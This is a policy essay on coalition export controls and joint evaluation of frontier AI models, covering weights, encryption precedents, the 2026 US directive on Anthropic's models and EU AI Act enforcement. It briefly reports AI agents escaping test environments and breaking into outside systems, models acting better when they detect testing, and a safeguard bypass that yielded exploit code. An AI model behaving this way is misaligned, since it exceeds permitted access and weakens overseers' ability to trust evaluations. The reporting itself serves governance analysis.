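In November 2026 ten of the countries went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Emirates' signature could be useful, since many of the illegal shipments that Starks studied passed through the country. But the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan are not on the list, so the group lacks the countries that make EUV machines, their mirrors and most advanced AI chips.

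The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of how governments will pay for and monitor both. Even if the whole fund went to ASML, it would cover less than 3% of the sales in China that the company could lose under the MATCH Act.

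## Model weights and access to models in the legal record

ASML can account for every EUV machine it has sold, but a developer could not track its model weights once a copy had left its servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It fits on a wallet-sized drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second can send it abroad in a little over two hours without a customs check. The sender still has the original. The recipient can make more copies at almost no cost, whereas a buyer of nerve agent ingredients eventually uses them up and has to order more.

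In the earlier formula for how far a coalition cuts supply, r is the fraction that outsiders can replace. It rises over years for chipmaking machines, as other countries learn to build them, but for a file of model weights it can go from zero to nearly one in a day, because one outsider with a copy can supply everyone who has the hardware to run the model.

Most customers send prompts to the developer's servers and never receive the model's weights. Just Security distinguishes two risks: someone who holds the weights can remove a model's restrictions or study how it works, but an adversary may need only the model's answers. Export law developed mainly around things that move from one country to another, and it is poorly suited to remote use.

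### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments faced a similar problem with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the United States kept strong encryption on its Munitions List, alongside tanks and missiles, and the State Department decided who could export it. In practice, products were easy to export only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so this method could not have broken the 128-bit keys available to Americans.

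Publication defeated US export controls on encryption software. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charging him. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook containing encryption code, but that a floppy disk with the same code needed a licence. MIT Press printed PGP's code as a book in 1995. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

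Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government on the ground that code is speech. A federal trial court agreed with him in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so it could rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing.

The United States moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a one-time review. People could also post encryption code online as long as they told the government where it was.

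Foreign suppliers contributed to this retreat. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The count helped American companies argue that the controls cost them sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Middle powers therefore had some influence on a superpower, but only by selling technology that Washington wanted to withhold. The American software industry and the courts probably mattered more than the foreign suppliers did.

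### Intrusion software

In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted surveillance controls that included an entry on hacking tools. It defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, or to defeat a computer's protections, that also extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The entry controlled the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with this software, and the technology for developing it. It did not control the software itself. Doing so would have required a licence from any traveller with an infected laptop.

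Security researchers objected most to the control on technology. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes code that exploits it. Explaining that code to a foreign manufacturer could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software, and criminals might find the same flaw while the researcher waited for a licence. The 2015 American draft made this worse because it offered few exceptions and officials would by default refuse licences for tools that exploited flaws unknown to the manufacturer. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it doubted that it could get licences in time.

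Wassenaar works by consensus, so the United States could not remove the entry from the common list by itself. Instead, it brought security researchers into its delegation and negotiated. In December 2017 the members narrowed the entry to systems that generate intrusion software, deliver it, or provide its "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

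Companies in the EU had needed licences since the end of 2014, but American companies came under the controls only in March 2022. The American rules include an exception that lets most legitimate security work continue without a licence. By then the EU had gone further than Wassenaar with a 2021 regulation that includes a catch-all control for unlisted surveillance products that a buyer may use for repression.

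Other governments adopted the British and French idea, though the United States took eight years and rewrote it first. The resulting controls were less successful at keeping spyware from buyers. Italy gave the Milan spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it in 2016, after a leak exposed sales to repressive governments. Israel, which follows Wassenaar's lists without being a member, licensed foreign sales of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware.

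A coalition that tried to define a dangerous AI model would face the researchers' objection again. People who test whether a model can break into computers use much the same prompts and tools as attackers, and they need to share their results across borders quickly.

### The exemption for published software

Wassenaar's General Software Note exempts software "in the public domain", meaning software made available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright alone does not count as such a restriction. The EU's list repeats the exemption, and American rules contain a similar one.

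An open-weight model would usually qualify for the exemption, so even if Wassenaar's members listed model weights, a developer could free its model from the control by publishing it. The exemption is less clear for weights published under licences that forbid some uses or require very large companies to ask permission, because a lawyer could argue that these terms restrict dissemination. Weights may also not count as software, since they are numbers that a program reads.

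A coalition could withdraw the exemption for the most capable models. Developers would then need a licence to publish them, as the United States tried to require for Bernstein's code, and could challenge that requirement under each member's laws on free expression. The requirement would also hurt the members' own companies, since smaller developers such as France's Mistral have used open releases to win customers from larger rivals. The G7 governments have so far emphasised the benefits of openness. In May 2026 their digital ministers adopted a common vocabulary for AI openness, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness opportunities* (2026).

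### The American control on weights

The United States wrote the first export control specifically for model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its AI diffusion rule created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The entry exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would therefore have become exempt.

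The rule also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights that developers abroad had trained on controlled chips, with exceptions for companies from close allies. A European or Japanese developer would have needed one of those exceptions to export its own model freely.

The Trump administration announced the rule's end on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, American officials were not enforcing any control-list entry for model weights when they decided, a year later, to keep a model from foreigners.

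### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which has fewer, went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order creating a voluntary process for developers and the government to cooperate on new models |
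| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet at Evian in France |
| 26 June | The department exempts "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the requirement for both models |
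| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The directive applied to exports to every country and to every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too, and the suspension lasted 18 days.

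Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow finding that did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model the company tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, the directive did not keep this ability from anyone. But the government's concern was broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

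Lawyers disputed whether the government had the power to issue the order, because no file had crossed a border. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review points out that a Fable user never sees the weights or the source code. It also notes that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. Mayer Brown cites three department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which found that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it.

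The government could respond that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts have less reason to decide the point.

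Tech Policy Press suggests that access to a hosted model may be harder to regulate than goods or software. In one respect the June case shows the reverse, since a single letter was enough to get a product withdrawn worldwide within hours, but it was difficult to withdraw it only from foreigners.

Anthropic got the order lifted by making concessions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint testing.

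### The allies and the G7

Britain asked for an exemption from the order and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The refusal counts against the idea that a country can secure access by being good at testing, although one refusal during a dispute may not predict later ones.

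At Evian, President Macron said Europeans would not buy American models if someone could "flip the switch" overnight. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Neither threatened to withhold anything from the United States.

G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) says the partners could be countries or companies. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, but the lunch where they spoke produced nothing binding, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

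The summit adopted nine leaders' statements, none devoted to frontier models. But in a passage published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to look into these models. Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, said the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards, and that ministers would complete the work in September.

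That month Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed a new safety organisation with his counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and the United States took part. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and mentioned a dedicated high-level group only as an option.

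This is weak evidence that the allies influenced Washington. The first exemption, on 26 June, restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners when the order ended. Washington may have taken the allies' complaints into account, but the public record suggests that the order ended because of Anthropic's concessions and its work with American officials.

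### Who holds the weights

The allies had little to offer in exchange because the most capable closed models belong to American companies. The developers invited to Evian from the other G7 countries included Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, sees their invitation as a sign that these countries want to depend less on the United States. But none of the six has a frontier model, and some work on different products. Black Forest Labs is known for image generators and Synthesia for videos with artificial presenters.

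Britain has a partial claim to one frontier developer, since Google DeepMind is based in London. British law applies to the people who work there, but the company belongs to an American parent that the US government can also direct. Europe controls less than 5% of global AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to figures DW attributes to the German economist Clemens Fuest.

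The strongest open-weight models come from China. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put Kimi K3 within one generation of the American frontier. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre, suggests that the gap may now be quarters rather than years. A government that withholds the best closed model from a buyer may therefore gain less than a year before the buyer can download something similar. Yet the American safety review of new models does not cover open-weight ones, according to *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (クラウド Watch, 2026).

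### Distillation

A developer can also copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has frequently warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have copied its models' abilities this way.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation through a platform designed to avoid detection. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, he also said the company had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers that it reached through Thailand. If he is right, Moonshot got around controls on both models and chips by using them remotely.

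Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and export restrictions were possible where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft. But neither accusation shows how much of the Chinese developers' progress came from distillation. Anthropic competes with these developers, the US government has an interest in attributing their progress to copying, and the developers have an interest in denying it.

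Even if distillation explains only a small part of that progress, anyone who sells access to a model lets customers copy some of its capabilities. A developer can close suspicious accounts, but the customers behind them can open new ones under other names or go to another developer, just as chemical buyers use front companies and second suppliers.

### What a coalition could control

Middle powers could require licences for the weights of their own developers' models. For now this would deny buyers very little, because anyone Mistral or Cohere turned away could download Kimi K3. Preparing the rules might still be worthwhile. Australia had a list of chemical precursors ready before most governments wanted one, and a coalition that had already defined which weights to control could act sooner if one of its members developed a much stronger or more specialised model.

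Hosting data centres offers a little more leverage, because American developers want foreign land and electricity for them. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* argues that Australia could gain leverage over frontier models by letting developers train them there. But the June directive covered transfers within foreign countries as well as exports from the United States, so it would have applied to a copy on an Australian server. The Australian government could seize the server, but no developer would then trust the country with another model.

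A more practical rule would require data centres in every member country to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing power. This could close routes like the one Kratsios described if the main hosting countries joined. For this purpose, Thailand's membership would matter more than that of several G7 countries.

Common security standards could slow the theft of weights, which becomes more likely as developers store copies in more places. If ten sites each had an independent 2% chance a year of having the weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft within five years would be 64%. A standard that cut each site's risk to 0.5% a year would lower that chance to 22%. American companies might accept such a standard as a condition of building in member countries, and the US government would have little reason to object to better protection for American models.

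A coalition could also adapt denial notifications. If a developer closed an account for distillation or attempted misuse, its government could warn the other members' governments, whose developers would then check before serving the same customer. Anthropic has promised to report significant safeguard failures and patterns of misuse to the US government. Middle powers could make similar reporting a condition of sale.

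Middle powers could also negotiate access together. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes current access standards as fragmented and ad hoc. Australian agencies negotiated their own access to an earlier version of Mythos, while Britain asked alone for an exemption in June and did not get one. A group of buyers could demand advance notice before a suspension, time to move hospitals and other essential services to another model, and the same treatment for every member. Developers could agree to some of this, but they cannot promise to disobey an American order.

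The US government would have to make that promise itself, and its policy remains unclear. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), by July the government was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its framework for these decisions was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, could not establish whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

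Open-weight models give buyers some protection in the meantime. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of Kimi K3 that another government has downloaded and runs on its own chips. A country that kept such a copy ready could refuse poor terms more easily. However, it would have to accept a somewhat weaker model and check carefully what the Chinese developer had trained it to do.

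## Joint evaluations and market rules as tried so far

A government has to test an AI model to find out what the developer trained it to do, whether it downloads a Chinese open-weight model or its hospitals rent an American one. Nine governments and the EU already compare their testing methods, and since August 2026 the EU has been able to fine a developer that refuses to let it evaluate a model.

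### An evaluation as an entry on a control list

A chemical regime's list identifies a valve by its materials and dimensions, but a list of dangerous models would have to identify them by their performance on a test, because nobody can reliably tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights.

Suppose several governments want to keep out of their markets any model that can break into company networks. The entry on their shared control list might say that a model fails if it completes more than 5 of 50 simulated attacks with its safeguards on. As in a supplier regime, each government would set the consequence in its own law. For example, it could ban sales until the developer fixes the problem.

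The entry would also have to specify testing details that an entry for a valve does not need, such as how many attempts a model gets at each task. A model with a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of completing it at least once in ten. Two governments using the same tasks and the same limit could therefore disagree on whether a model passes if they allowed different numbers of attempts. Results also depend on capability elicitation, the work testers put into prompts and tools to get a model's best performance, so a hurried tester is likely to find a model less capable than a patient tester would.

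Non-members could copy the Australia Group's lists because the group publishes them. But testers can't safely publish a whole AI evaluation, since developers could train their models on the questions and attackers could use some of the material. Canada's institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive chemical, biological and hacking data, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under this approach, a country outside the coalition could copy the method but would have to write its own questions or trust a member's results.

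### The network of institutes

Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

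The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and RUSI describes its mandate as reoriented around national security. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, promised that the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The members have run three joint exercises.

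| Date | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers about a given text, use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Following safety rules in ten languages |
| July 2025 (results) | Singapore and Britain | A mix of open-weight and closed models | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud, cybersecurity |

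The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise as a proof of concept ahead of the network's opening meeting in San Francisco. The testers found that seemingly small differences in method, and in how each institute hosted the model, could change the results. Two laboratories that analyse the same chemical should agree on what it is, but the institutes had to work out why their figures differed even though they tested identical copies of a model.

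Australia contributed to the second exercise. Its Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the exercise in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) as a step towards a shared method for multilingual testing. The participants ran tests with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts asked for help with violent and non-violent crime, sought private information or copyrighted material, or tried to get round the safeguards. How well the safeguards held depended on the language and the type of request, so English results alone would not have been enough for the Kenyan government to judge the safeguards in Kiswahili. The testers also had an AI model mark the answers, and its marks did not always match those of human reviewers.

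The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led that on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Because agent testing was so new, the participants concentrated on problems of method and put little weight on the models' scores.

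The United States helped lead the first exercise, but the published lists of participants in the other two do not include it. This is good evidence that middle powers can organise joint tests without a superpower. But running these tests was easier than enforcing a control would be. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so no developer had to agree to the tests. The purpose was to improve methods, so no model could officially fail and no government had to act on a result.

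In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice guidance, written for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, and elicit capabilities, all of which a common entry would need to specify. The AI Security Institute says the guidance complements an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so the United States still shapes the common method. The members plan more guidance, particularly on agents. They have yet to agree on thresholds, or on whether to test a model alone or the whole product around it. The scope of testing matters because a model may pass a test as a chatbot but fail once a company gives it a browser and passwords.

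The institutes have spread more readily than any rule. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have set up bodies like Britain's, often with British help. Their resources vary widely. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* puts the funding for Australia's new institute at $29.9 million, and argues that standards work gives Australia little say over the rules Washington makes through export licences.

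### What Britain sees before release

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Paul Sandle of Reuters in August 2026 that the country's AI Security Institute got almost every Western frontier model before release, and that only the United States had similar access. Sandle reports that this access rests on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others.

The institute cannot compel a company to share a model. Its researchers also do not learn how developers trained the leading models, and it keeps much of its research private, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Developers have a commercial reason to cooperate because the institute gives them free expert testing and cannot fine them.

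The UK AI Security Institute twice went without access to new American models in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to British testers, although similar American organisations had access, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The reason given was "because they're American companies", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

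Britain had no legal remedy for either refusal. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). British diplomacy may have caused the reversal, which would count as influence on a superpower, but American officials may also have decided they wanted the British results.

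Even when testers have full access, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with real users, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The institute studies whether models do this, according to The Star.

Testing also carries risks. In 122 test runs on 25–28 July, testers at a British institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some agents reached real systems, though the institute found no resulting harm. If a coalition spread such tests across many countries, every laboratory would need to contain the agents it tested.

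MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release. Narayan has said that the government would consider regulation if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public. The September refusals strengthen the case for regulation, but Britain would still have to enforce its law against American companies whose own government might tell them to refuse.

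### What the EU can compel

The EU's leverage comes from its market. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and the European Commission enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. The Commission had to rely on cooperation until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission can now demand documents and, under *Article 92* of the Act, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what a developer may have to provide, which can include the model's weights and every level of access its own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to stop logging what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret.

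*Article 93* lets the Commission ask a developer, after an evaluation, to reduce a risk or to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds on first examination that the developer has broken the Act. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing access.

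According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. But for a developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the largest single fine would equal 15% of a year's European revenue, and the company would lose more by leaving the EU market. The power to stop sales is therefore a stronger threat than fines to a company that is prepared to pay them.

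The Commission may struggle to use these powers. Christoph describes the AI Office as under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it should have at least 160 people supervising such models by 2030. The Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice". According to RUSI, developers are also wary of giving the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Britain may therefore learn more about unreleased models through voluntary access than the EU does with the power to require it.

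### The hacking incidents and the research exemption

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 will test how far the Act reaches. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

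Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Legal experts have pointed out that both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission can also point out that some duties begin before release, since developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

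Whether the exemption applies depends largely on what "release" means. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act may apply once a company puts a model to work internally, even if no customer can buy it. The exemption would also fit poorly if the company was testing a model it already sold. The article excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, but the Act's definition of such testing describes planned trials better than an accidental escape.

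If the companies' reading prevails, the EU can keep a dangerous model from its consumers but has little power over what the developer does with it before release. Other coalition members that copied the Act would have the same gap. They could close it by requiring tests before a company uses a powerful model internally, but only a country where the developer has staff or data centres could easily enforce that requirement.

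### Withdrawal and retaliation

A developer that dislikes a country's test can stay out of its market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model deprives European users of it and may also leave the European Commission without legal grounds to examine it, because the AI Act's duties mostly apply only to models on the European market.

A shared test would give developers less reason to withdraw from small markets. Suppose each country's test costs a developer €50 million and a small market earns it €20 million, so the developer skips that country. If five such countries accepted the result of one test, the developer would pay €50 million to earn €100 million. Small countries therefore have the most to gain from a common evaluation, whereas a common export denial would mean giving up sales.

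The US government can also withhold models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June 2026 and that the US directive took it away days later. Under either an American cut-off or a European ban, the developer would lose its European revenue and Europeans would lose the model. A ban would therefore put little pressure on a US administration that was ready to impose the same losses itself, though it could still worry the developer. The United States could also retaliate with tariffs.

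### One failed test and seven authorities

Suppose the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Singapore adopt the test with 50 simulated attacks. They also agree on a no-undercut rule: if a model has failed in one member's territory, the others will consult that member before letting a company sell it. Britain's institute then tests an unreleased American model, which completes 12 of the 50 attacks.

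Britain would have to notify the other six members of the model's version, safeguards, test settings and score. But the institute got the model through a voluntary agreement. If that agreement requires confidentiality, Britain might be unable to send the notification, and a developer that expected Britain to send one might stop submitting models. The members would need to make sharing a condition of access.

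The coalition would also have to decide what counts as the same model. A developer can add a filter in days and sell the model under another name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable's stronger safeguards might let it pass a test that Mythos failed. If one product fails, every product with the same weights should be treated as having failed until it passes its own test. The rule should also cover lightly retrained versions, or a developer could avoid it with a few more hours of training.

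The next step would be harder than in a chemical regime. A listed chemical can't be exported without a licence, so a government can keep to the no-undercut rule by not issuing one. Companies generally don't need a licence to launch a general-purpose model, so each member would have to intervene to stop a sale, and few have the power to do that.

| Authority | Can it demand the model for testing? | Can it stop the sale? |
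|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes, on its own findings |
| Britain | No | Not through its institute |
| South Korea | In part, under its AI Basic Act | It can order a company to correct violations of that Act |
| Japan | It can investigate and give guidance | Its 2025 AI law has no penalties |
| Canada, Australia, Singapore | They rely mainly on voluntary cooperation | Only if some more general law applies |

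Even the EU could not simply enforce the British result. Failing a foreign test does not breach the AI Act, so the Commission would have to demand access to the model and evaluate it, or find evidence of a breach. Its decision would then apply in all 27 member states, which gives the EU something stronger than a no-undercut rule within its own borders. But the developer could still launch in Britain, where testers had found the problem, while the Commission kept the model out of the EU.

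To make the rule work, the other six governments would need laws that let them suspend a launch for a short period, perhaps 30 days, when a partner reports a failure. The EU would need to accept such a report as grounds for an interim measure. During the suspension, each government could hear Britain's reasons and repeat the test. As in the Australia Group, it could then approve the sale anyway.

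A confirmation step would also guard against mistakes. If each of the seven authorities tested every model independently and wrongly failed 5% of safe ones, a safe model would have a 30% chance of failing at least one test. If a second laboratory had to reproduce the first failure before anyone suspended sales, the chance of a wrongful suspension would drop to about 1.5%. However, the laboratories would use the same method, so they might make the same errors, and the extra test would keep a dangerous model on the market longer.

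Even if all seven acted, the model would remain on sale in the United States, and people in member countries could use it through foreign intermediaries. If the developer published the weights, suspending sales would achieve very little. The rule would most affect a company that wanted to sell openly to hospitals, banks and governments in all seven markets, because that company would have a reason to fix the fault before launch, whatever the US government required.
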